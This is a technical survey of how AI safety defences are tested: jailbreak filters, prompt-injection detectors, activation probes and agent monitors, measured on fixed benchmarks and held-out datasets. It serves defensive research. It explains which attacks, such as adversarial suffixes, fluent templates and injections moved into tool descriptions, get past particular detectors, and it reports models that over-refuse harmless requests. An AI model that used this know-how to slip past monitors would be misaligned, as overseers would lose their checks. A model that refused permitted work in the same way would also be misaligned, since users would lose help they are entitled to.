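# Closed-world and open-world evaluation of AI safety defences

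## What closed-world and open-world tests are

Closed-world and open-world tests are two ways to measure how well a defence protects an AI system. A defence is a component meant to stop or flag harmful use of the system, or harmful behaviour by it. Most defences are detectors, which read an input or watch an agent (a model that acts through tools) and label it as attack or normal. A closed-world test draws its attacks and normal cases from the same fixed distributions as the detector's training data. An open-world test uses attacks, normal cases or both that differ from the training data, and these may include kinds absent from it.

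A deployed detector faces conditions closer to the open world. Attackers drop methods that stop working, and ordinary users and agents take up new tasks. A detector can therefore do very well in a closed-world test and much worse once deployed.

### The defences and the attacks they face

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety policy, for example by explaining how to commit a crime. A prompt injection is text under an attacker's control that a model, or an application built on it, treats as instructions. Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that an attacker may use a prompt injection to jailbreak a model, steal data or misuse tools. They call an injection indirect when the attacker plants it in outside content, such as a web page or an email, that the application later feeds to the model.

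Jailbreak filters screen the exchange between user and model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage filter, in which lightweight classifiers check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to ones that use more compute. The filter refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

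Prompt-injection detectors look for instructions that an attacker has inserted into a model's input. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests released detectors from ProtectAI and Meta on injections typed directly into the prompt, injections hidden in a document, roleplay jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. The harmless prompts expose detectors that have learned little beyond the vocabulary of attacks, because those detectors flag them as injections.

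Other defences use a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that the model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is running the probe, whereas a text monitor needs a second language model to read the whole conversation. The team, at Google DeepMind, also found that probes were fragile when the inputs changed, especially when the probes were trained on short inputs and tested on long ones.

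Monitoring a team of agents poses a different problem, because a compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to the others. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents the team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links, and scores single agents, small groups and the whole graph for unusual behaviour.

### The basic measures

A detector typically gives each case a score and flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose that a test holds 1,000 cases, with these invented results at two thresholds:

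| | Cases | Flagged at the lower threshold | Flagged at the higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 80 | 55 |
| Normal cases | 900 | 45 | 9 |

The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80% at the lower threshold and 55% at the higher. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags, here 5% and 1%. At the higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. Neither rate depends on how many attacks the test contains, but because attacks are rare in real traffic, a given false alarm rate is more burdensome there than the table suggests.

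Developers usually choose the threshold by fixing a budget for false alarms. They score a sample of normal cases, $C$, and place the threshold so that only a share $\alpha$ of them lies above it:

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score of case $x$ and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile below which a share $1-\alpha$ of the scores fall. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set the threshold of their probe so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. It then detected 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor. The 5% limit was set on the validation sample, and the probe may flag a different share of harmless requests from another population.

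The attack success rate is the share of attacks that achieve their aim with the defence in place. It is usually lower than the share of attacks that the detector misses, since the model may refuse some of the missed attacks. If the model refused 12 of the 20 attacks missed at the lower threshold in the table, the attack success rate would be 8%. When Alfano and colleagues replayed a set of attacks on their own model, an estimated 8.27% succeeded without the probe and 0.56% with it. They counted an attack as blocked if the probe had flagged it by the end of the response. For teams of agents, the rate also depends on when it is measured, because errors spread as the agents talk. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) therefore reports attack success after a stated number of rounds of messages. Its monitor has no score threshold and labels the three most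 unusual agents as attackers, so it would raise three false alarms in a team with no attacker.

One more measure, the AUC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Pairing each attack in the table with each normal case gives 90,000 pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the attack has the higher score, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

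A detector can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at a given threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations, layer by layer, with those of stored harmless and harmful examples. On the open model Llama-2, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for a family of jailbreaks that attach an adversarial suffix to the request. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected 11.4% of these attacks. Their scores fell in a narrow band just under the threshold, so letting false alarms rise from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised detection to 100%.

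### The closed-world assumption

Let $P_{\text{att}}$ be the distribution from which attacks come and $P_{\text{norm}}$ the distribution of normal cases. The closed-world assumption is that each stays the same from training to test to use:

$$P_{\text{att}}^{\text{train}} = P_{\text{att}}^{\text{test}} = P_{\text{att}}^{\text{use}}, \qquad P_{\text{norm}}^{\text{train}} = P_{\text{norm}}^{\text{test}} = P_{\text{norm}}^{\text{use}}$$

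Classical learning theory makes the same assumption for a single distribution of inputs and labels. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss* (2022) relaxes it by giving each moment its own distribution, an idea that also underlies malware tests run in order of time. Zhang and colleagues do this for both sides of the detection problem at once, writing $P_{\text{att}}^{(t)}$ and $P_{\text{norm}}^{(t)}$ for the distributions at round $t$ of a deployment. The detection rate $D_t$ and the false alarm rate $F_t$ then also depend on time:

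$$D_t = \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{att}}^{(t)}}[s(x) > \tau], \qquad F_t = \Pr_{x \sim P_{\text{norm}}^{(t)}}[s(x) > \tau]$$

For a static defence, one that nobody retrains or adjusts, the scoring function $s$ and the threshold $\tau$ are constants, so its detection and false alarm rates depend only on the distributions of attacks and normal behaviour. If neither distribution drifts, the closed-world score carries over to use, apart from sampling error. If only the attacks drift, the detection rate changes and the false alarm rate stays the same. This happens to a shop's chatbot when jailbreakers share new templates but customers ask the same questions as before. If only normal behaviour drifts, only the false alarm rate changes, as may happen when a company gives its agents new tools and their routine work stops resembling the training data. If both drift, as Zhang and colleagues assume throughout,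 both rates change. A test with new attacks but old normal cases therefore cannot reveal a change in the false alarm rate.

This separation ends once an operator resets the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues first set MTK's threshold for 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Dolly prompts were also among MTK's stored harmless examples, which may have widened the gap, but a simple filter for improbable text, which stores no examples, also exceeded the 5% target on all four models. On Llama-2, MTK with the Dolly threshold flagged 23.6% of the real users' prompts and, on average over twelve attack families, 96.5% of the attacks. With a threshold set on real users' prompts, it flagged 5.4% of those prompts and 57.0% of the same attacks. A change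 in normal traffic therefore causes more false alarms if the operator leaves the threshold alone, and can lead to more missed attacks if the operator corrects it.

An open-world test can separate training and test data by type of input instead of by time. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on short inputs and conversations of several turns, then tested them on long harmless inputs, long attacks, existing jailbreaks and attacks from an automated red-teamer. They had used none of these types in training or in choosing the threshold. Zhang and colleagues separate the data by round instead.

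### Three kinds of change

"Drift" covers changes that do quite different things to a detector. It helps to write the attack distribution as a mixture of families, each with a weight $\pi_k$ and a distribution of its own:

$$P_{\text{att}}^{(t)} = \sum_k \pi_k^{(t)} P_k^{(t)}$$

The weights can change, which gives new mixtures of known cases. A family's own distribution can change, which gives new variants of known attacks. The sum can also gain a term, which represents a new kind of attack. Normal behaviour can be split in the same way, into coding questions, translations, tool calls and so on. Research on data streams makes similar distinctions. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) separates a change in the proportions of classes from a change within a class. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) separates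 new examples of known classes from examples of unknown ones.

A new mixture of attacks can lower a detector's average detection rate even if its rate for each family of attacks stays the same. On Llama-3, MTK detected 95.6% of AutoDAN jailbreaks and 0.2% of suffix attacks. Its detection rate would be 86% in a test with nine AutoDAN prompts for each suffix attack, but would fall below 10% if attackers reversed those proportions. This is the easiest harm to guard against, because anyone with the rate for each family can recompute the average for any mixture.

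New variants of an attack family make the detection rates for that family out of date. The attacker's aim stays the same, but the text changes enough to move the detector's score across the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 harmful requests with the suffix attack and ran them again with the suffix removed. On Llama-3, MTK detected 0.7% of the requests with the suffix and 96.9% without it. On Llama-2, the figures were 11.2% and 93.5%. But on Mistral, MTK detected nearly all of the requests either way.

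Changes of form can also cause errors on harmless inputs. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, applies three transformations to 333 harmless prompts and 333 injections: wrapping the prompt in JSON so that it looks like tool output, burying it in surrounding text, and putting an official-looking instruction in front. These transformations mainly increased false alarms, because the detectors had learned to associate certain surface forms with attacks. The benchmark distinguishes them from changes of subject matter, to medicine, law, finance or code, which expose gaps in what a detector has learned about content.

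A detector returns a label even for a new kind of attack that its training did not prepare it to recognise. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) explains why, using a common type of classifier that divides the space of possible inputs with a plane. Every input on one side gets the same label, however far it is from any training example. A linear activation probe with a threshold divides its space in the same way. The label it gives a new kind of attack depends on how the plane happens to extend into regions the training data never covered, so good results on known families are weak evidence of how it will label new ones. Zhang and colleagues note that existing detectors tend to label such attacks as normal. One response is to let the detector answer "unknown", but legitimate behaviour can be new too, and a detector that treats everything unfamiliar as hostile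 will raise false alarms whenever users find a new use for the system.

Test designers partly choose where to draw the line between a variant and a new kind of attack. A harmful request translated into Zulu could count as either, depending on how they group attacks, so two tests of "unseen" attacks may differ considerably in difficulty. The mixture also doesn't capture what the drift literature calls real drift, in which the inputs stay the same but the correct label changes. For example, an agent's access to a payroll file is an intrusion until the company assigns the agent payroll work. After that, a detector trained on the old labels misclassifies the access, even though it was trained on such cases.

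### Where the terms come from

In logic, a system that makes the closed-world assumption treats any statement not known to be true as false. The phrase reached security research through *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010), which examined the use of machine learning to detect network intrusions. A popular strategy was to learn a profile of normal traffic and flag deviations from it. Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded. More recently, *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) likens monitoring agents' tool calls to network intrusion detection, with the caveat that attacks on agents mostly change the content of the calls and leave the metadata, on which many network monitors rely, unchanged.

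Scheirer and colleagues brought a parallel idea to computer vision. In closed-set recognition, the developer knows all the test classes at training time; in open-set recognition, unknown classes can turn up during testing. They measured how far a problem departs from the closed case:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

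If a system trains on ten classes and has to recognise those ten, the test's openness is 0 when it contains only those classes and about 29% when it contains thirty in total. "Toward Open Set Recognition" also defines "open space risk", the share of the region labelled positive that lies far from any positive training example, and proposes that classifiers should keep this risk small as well as fit their data.

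Tests with unknown classes or unfamiliar inputs need not include an attacker, but *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) added one. The attacker starts from an image unlike anything in the training data and alters it until the classifier assigns it a chosen label with high confidence. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs that caught close to 85% of unaltered unfamiliar images missed up to 99.8% of altered ones. The attack also achieved its chosen label up to four times as often as attacks that started from familiar images, when both were tried against defences built for altered familiar images. Adding a few altered unfamiliar images to the training data helped, even against images from sources left out of training. A follow-up, *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020), combined the two kinds of defence and found a trade-off between recognising unfamiliar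 inputs and resisting altered ones.

"Open-world evaluation" also has an unrelated meaning. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for testing what AI systems can do on long, messy, real tasks, such as publishing an app.

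## The case for fixed benchmarks

A fixed benchmark is a published set of test cases with a published scoring rule, so any developer can run it on any defence. Before such benchmarks existed, results from different papers were hard to compare. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier papers on automated jailbreaking, and the papers rarely compared the same attacks. Nobody had standardised how many tokens (word fragments) the attacked model should generate before a classifier judges the answer. This setting alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%, so two papers could have reported rates of 40% and 50% for the same attack on the same model.

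A fixed test also takes little compute to repeat. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, an attack that searches for an adversarial suffix, needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings. Reusing an archived suffix takes only one answer from the model and one verdict from a judge. A developer can therefore rerun old attacks after every change to a filter, much as software engineers rerun old tests after every change to a program. If the new version misses attacks that the old one caught, the developer can see that the change has weakened the defence against those attacks.

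### RobustBench

The model for these benchmarks came from image classification. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that its correct label stays the same, but the classifier mislabels it. More than 3,000 papers had appeared on the subject by the time Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench*, and it was often unclear which defences worked and which only defeated the usual attacks. RobustBench ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. On its main leaderboard, which uses CIFAR-10's small photographs, an attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable, so the benchmark runs attacks and counts the images still labelled correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more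 errors.

The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. Three of them use the classifier's gradients, which show how its output responds to small changes in the input. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the outputs. None of the four needs tuning, so AutoAttack avoids a common error, in which a badly tuned attack makes a defence look strong.

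RobustBench excludes classifiers that behave randomly, solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, or have gradients that are generally zero. Such designs often make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Croce and colleagues accepted that the exclusions might bias the leaderboard, because they thought reliable scores mattered more than including every defence. Entrants normally have to share their trained model, and the maintainers run the test themselves.

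A standard test can show that a published defence barely works. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a defence from a 2019 computer vision conference with a robust accuracy of 0.28% and one from a 2020 machine learning conference with 0.26%. An ordinary classifier with no defence gets 0%.

AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest score from any attack, and the maintainers invite outsiders to submit attacks. One defence would have been first with 75.28%, but an added attack lowered its score to 73.10%, which put it second. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% and dropped from fifth to sixteenth. The software also prints a warning if Square Attack noticeably lowers the score after the gradient attacks have finished, since an attack with less information should not do better. Croce and colleagues added this warning after a case in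 which a defence's designers had reported 52.4%, AutoAttack lowered that to 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered it further to 7.40%.

Croce and colleagues worried that both defences and attacks could overfit. Designers might adapt new defences to AutoAttack, which is one reason for inviting other attacks. Researchers also kept testing new attacks on the same two well-known defences, and some attacks may already have overfitted to them. On one of these defences, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Croce and colleagues also cautioned that a good score "does not guarantee the safety" of a deployed model.

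RobustBench is now mostly of historical interest. In April 2026 its top CIFAR-10 score was 73.71%, up from 44.04% for a defence published in 2018, and no entry was dated later than 2024. Researchers seem to have stopped competing on it, although the test isn't saturated. The top classifier labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, but attacks make it mislabel about a further 20% of all the images.

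### Benchmarks for language models

The design carried over to language models, partly through the same people. Edoardo Debenedetti worked on RobustBench, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). HarmBench and JailbreakBench test whether a jailbreak gets a model to carry out a harmful request. AgentDojo tests whether an injection in a tool's output gets an agent to carry out an attacker's goal while it works on a user's task.

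| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AgentDojo (first version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 510 harmful behaviours, of which 410 form the test set | 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on the same topics | 629 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, in four simulated workplaces |
| Model's answer | 512 tokens, always the likeliest next token | 150 tokens by default, always the likeliest next token | A series of tool calls |
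| Judge | A fine-tuned Llama 2 model, with a separate check for copyrighted text | Llama 3 70B with a fixed prompt | Code that inspects the agent's output and the state of the workplace |
| Left open | Attacks and defences | Attacks and defences | Attacks, defences and the design of the agent |

HarmBench's rules forbid developers to tune attacks or defences on its test set. Its first run compared 18 attack methods on 33 models. No attack worked on every model, and no model resisted every attack. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench as especially valuable for repeated rounds of safety training, because developers can improve attacks and defences against each other under controlled conditions.

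JailbreakBench adds an archive of successful jailbreaks, which lets later researchers rerun them word for word. The benchmark also includes harmless requests, which expose models that get a low attack success rate by refusing too much. Llama-2, which resisted most of the attacks, also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests. Chao and colleagues also suggest training defences on the archive. Testing such a defence on the archive would then repeat attacks from its training, so publishing a fixed benchmark tends to turn it into a closed-world test.

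AgentDojo uses code to judge the agent because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a language model judge. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a static benchmark, arguing that it is easy to build a defence against any one attack, so they designed AgentDojo to let others add new attacks. But many later papers run the attack that came with it, which makes it a fixed benchmark in practice.

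That attack is now weak against some models. In 2024 it succeeded in about 48% of cases against GPT-4o. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a success rate below 10% against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence, and 0.0% with a filter called PIGuard. The filter also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. Newly generated attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite the filter.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under the default prompt in *Render Before Reading* (2026), partly because the agent often put off financial actions when the instructions left out details. The experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent that it had enough information to act. Attacks on other models still succeed often enough to show whether a defence helps. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of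 54.9% against GPT-4.1 with injections in tool outputs.

The results published with HarmBench and JailbreakBench show that a benchmark's saturation depends on the attack. On JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, a popular handwritten template succeeded against Llama-2 0% of the time, GCG 3%, and a random search over suffixes 90%. These results are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they can't show how saturated either benchmark is for 2026 models.

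### Noise

Results from a fixed set of test cases can still be imprecise. Beyer and colleagues note that the common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even for new prompts of exactly the same kind. Some papers use subsets of 40 or 50 prompts, often without documenting the choice.

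Small differences in method add to this. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama model with several reasonable settings for the chat template, token filtering and numerical precision, and got success rates between 71% and 85%. They also used two popular judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT, to score more than five million answers. The attack success rates based on the two judges' scores differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models.

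They mostly recommend more standardisation: larger datasets used in full, documented settings, several judges, and a manual check of perhaps 100 answers for each new attack or defence. They concede that small datasets make research faster and are good enough when an effect is large. But one of their criticisms does count against fixed benchmarks. HarmBench and JailbreakBench have the model always choose the most likely next token, which makes results repeatable, but real chatbots choose with some randomness. A model that looks safe in the test may therefore still give harmful answers a significant fraction of the time in actual use.

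Moving tests, whose cases change over time, have the same problems and add another. Let $m(d, T)$ be the share of attacks in test $T$ that defence $d$ misses. Suppose that a developer replaces defence $d_1$ with $d_2$ while the test changes from $T_1$ to $T_2$. The change in the share missed is

$$m(d_2,T_2)-m(d_1,T_1)=\underbrace{m(d_2,T_1)-m(d_1,T_1)}_{\text{effect of the new defence}}+\underbrace{m(d_2,T_2)-m(d_2,T_1)}_{\text{effect of the new test}}$$

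On a fixed test, none of the change in score comes from a change in the test. On a moving test, a better defence can score worse because the attacks got harder, and the developer can't separate the two effects without going back to the original test, $T_1$. The judge's errors may also change, since new attacks can produce answers unlike any in its training data. The developer also can't estimate the noise by repeating the measurement if the second run uses different cases.

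A fixed test also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an old filter catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and a new one catches 880. If each filter had faced its own random sample, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. If both faced the same attacks, the developer can look at the cases where they disagree. Say the new filter misses 25 attacks that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed. The same difference is then about 3.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to occur by chance.

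The best argument against abandoning fixed benchmarks is that they let testers compare two defences on the same attacks. Moving tests also allow this if the tester archives the attacks from each round and runs both defences on all of them, but each archived round is then a fixed benchmark.

### What a fixed score establishes

Let $A$ be the set of all attacks available to an attacker and $K$ the known attacks in the benchmark. Since $K$ is part of $A$,

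$$\max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in K} \text{ASR}(a)$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a known attack succeeds often, the defence has a weakness that an attacker can use. If every known attack fails, the inequality only gives a low floor for the worst case and leaves the ceiling open. Chao and colleagues make the same point about the archived jailbreaks with which they tested defences.

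A perplexity filter blocks improbable text, such as the gibberish suffixes that GCG produces. In their results on the open model Vicuna, GCG succeeded 80% of the time without a defence, and its archived prompts succeeded 3% of the time with the filter. A fluent handwritten template succeeded 90% of the time with or without the filter. A benchmark containing only GCG would therefore have made the filter look more effective than it is.

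Mazeika and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a model to resist GCG. GCG's success rate fell to 5.9% against their model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B, but the training helped less against attacks that work differently.

Moving a known attack to a new place can change its success rate. Sakib and colleagues put identical injections either in a tool's output, as AgentDojo normally does, or in the tool's description. The success rate rose from 8.8% to 74.6% for Gemini-3-Flash and fell from 54.9% to 6.8% for GPT-4.1. Among the 13 models tested, 35 of the 78 possible pairs changed order. For most models, though, the usual test missed little, since the higher of the two rates exceeded the tool-output rate by a median of 1.4 percentage points.

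Even for attacks of the same kind, a perfect score leaves some doubt. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence. A defence's recorded failures also need checking, because a judge may count a harmless answer as harmful, and Beyer and colleagues found that widely used attack code, including HarmBench's, often fails to exclude special tokens that an ordinary user couldn't enter.

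A score on a fixed benchmark is useful for rejecting a defence that fails, comparing defences on the attacks tested, and noticing when an update has made a defence worse. It also estimates performance on new cases from the same source. It is poor evidence that a defence will stop other attacks, and detectors tend to score lower on datasets they were not trained on.

### How long a benchmark stays valid

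Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, objects that nothing guarantees a fixed set of attacks will stay representative. New attacks routinely get past defences that withstood the old ones, so a leaderboard's ranking holds only for a time. The objection applies widely, since Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed tested only known risks defined in advance.

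The usual reply is that maintainers can update a benchmark and number the versions. Yu and colleagues themselves recommend adding newly discovered attacks to benchmarks. The maintainers of RobustBench offer to add any better attack, and Chao and colleagues planned periodic updates to JailbreakBench. AgentDojo has already grown from 629 cases to 949 in the version that *SecOPD* (2026) used.

Updating a benchmark makes results harder to compare across versions, as AgentDojo shows. All its added cases are in the office suite, Workspace, which grew from 240 cases to 560, or from 38% of the total to 59%. This change in the mix alone can shift an agent's overall attack success rate. To compare old and new defences fairly, someone has to rerun the old ones on the new version. This is possible with RobustBench, which collects the trained models. It is harder for defences built on commercial models,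 because the models' owners may change or withdraw them.

A benchmark also stays current only if someone keeps updating it, and updates can only add attacks that someone has already found. When a new attack comes into use, the benchmark overstates how well defences vulnerable to it protect until the next version is released.

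## The case for holding out whole datasets and attack types

Another view is that a test can stay fixed as long as its cases come from sources that contributed nothing to the training data. Developers often pool several public datasets, shuffle the prompts and set some aside for testing. These new test prompts come from the same sources as the training prompts, so a detector that has learned patterns specific to those sources will score better than it would on prompts from elsewhere.

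The choice of split can greatly change a detector's measured accuracy. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that the same detector, with the same settings, got 100% accuracy on a random split and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types withheld from training. The prompts came from shared templates, and in the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

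### The procedure

The usual method is five-fold cross-validation:

1. Pool all the datasets, shuffle the prompts and divide them into five equal parts, or folds.
2. Train a detector on four folds and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each fold has served once as the test, then combine the results.

A held-out dataset test, or leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test, keeps the datasets apart:

1. Set one dataset aside.
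2. Train a new detector on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat for every dataset, then combine the results.

For datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$ and a measure $M$, such as accuracy, the result for dataset $i$ is

$$\text{LODO}_i = M\big(f_{\text{all except } D_i},\; D_i\big)$$

where $f$ is the detector trained on the datasets in the subscript. Both methods test on every prompt exactly once, and differ only in which prompts stay together. LODO trains one detector per dataset, which takes minutes for a small probe but could be prohibitive for a large fine-tuned model.

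Testers can hold out other things in the same way, such as an attack type or the model under attack. They can also use a single fixed split. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains on three public datasets and tests on three fixed collections from elsewhere. This takes less compute, but the result depends on one choice of test data. *Gate AI* (2026) still uses cross-validation for its headline score on 16 public benchmarks. It adds a version that keeps near-duplicate prompts in the same fold, and it uses LODO as a further check.

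### How far scores fall

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the most detailed study of this kind. Fomin, of the security firm Zenity, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and injections planted in emails, code or tool outputs. The harmless prompts include office emails, questions and instructions. Fomin merged two of the password datasets because they used the same system prompt, leaving 17 datasets to hold out. Six contain only attacks, five only harmless prompts, and six both.

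The detector is an activation probe. It multiplies each number in the model's final-layer activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is malicious. On Llama-3.1-8B, cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996 and LODO gave 0.912. The share of attack–normal pairs in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Three other models showed similar or larger gaps:

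| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Cross-validation makes the four models look equally good, although the Qwen probes generalise much worse than the others. The gaps between cross-validated and held-out accuracy may be slightly too small, because Fomin chose the layer for the Gemma and Qwen probes by its held-out accuracy.

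The average also hides large differences between datasets. Six of the datasets come with an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was missing from training:

| Dataset | Familiar dataset | Dataset held out | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
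| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (jailbreaks and harmless prompts) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (office emails, all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (injections and harmless prompts) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard (injections and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns are based on different samples of each dataset, so the falls are approximate. The deepset test split has only 116 prompts, too few to distinguish a fall of 2.5 points from none. But sampling error can't explain falls of 16 to 25 points on thousands of prompts.

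Since every Enron email is harmless, an accuracy of 82.6% means a false alarm rate of 17.4%, compared with 0.8% when the probe had trained on other Enron emails. A company that put this probe in front of an email assistant could expect a far higher false alarm rate than in the usual test.

The kind of attack does not predict the result well either. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench when each was held out. The Llama probe also detected 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none.

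The 0.912 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915, which is narrow because the study used 105,000 prompts. The uncertainty is much larger for a developer who wants to know how the probe will do on the next unfamiliar source, because there are only 17 sources to go by, and accuracy on them ranges from 42.8% to 99.6%.

The other is the pooling of scores. AUC can't be calculated for a dataset with only attacks, so Fomin combined scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. For the mixed datasets, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Some of the fall in AUC may therefore reflect mismatched scales rather than a failure to rank attacks above harmless prompts within a dataset. Mismatched scales would still be a problem for an operator, who has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic.

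### How a detector can learn the dataset

Suppose that a developer trains a detector on two datasets. One holds 100 attacks, all written as chat messages, and 80 of them tell the model to ignore its instructions. The other holds 100 harmless emails, each with a subject line, and 5 of them happen to use similar words ("ignore my earlier instructions and ship to the new address"). The detector could learn either of two rules:

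| Rule | Accuracy on the two training datasets | Accuracy on a new dataset of 100 emails with injections and 100 without |
|---|---|---|
| Flag anything without a subject line | 100% | 50% |
| Flag anything that says to ignore instructions | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The last figure assumes that the wording is as common in the new emails as in the old data. Training favours the subject-line rule because it fits the data perfectly. Cross-validation favours it too, since every fold contains chat attacks and harmless emails in the same formats. The rule catches no attacks in the new dataset.

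The developer couldn't run a leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test on these two datasets, because removing either one would leave only one label in the training data. With more datasets the test works, and it lowers the score of any rule that identifies the source of the data instead of an attack.

The real data contains many such rules. Fomin trained a classifier to tell which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. For 11 of the 17 datasets in the held-out tests, knowing the dataset is enough to know the label. The reverse of the toy example may have happened with Enron. The attack dataset LLMail consists entirely of malicious emails with a subject and a body, so when Enron is held out, the training data contains many more malicious emails than harmless ones.

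To look for shortcuts inside the detector, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, few of them active at once and many of them interpretable. A probe trained on these features gives feature $j$ a weight $w_j$. Retraining without dataset $i$ gives it a new weight, $w_j^{(-i)}$. The feature's retention is the smallest fraction of its weight that survives the removal of any one dataset:

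$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

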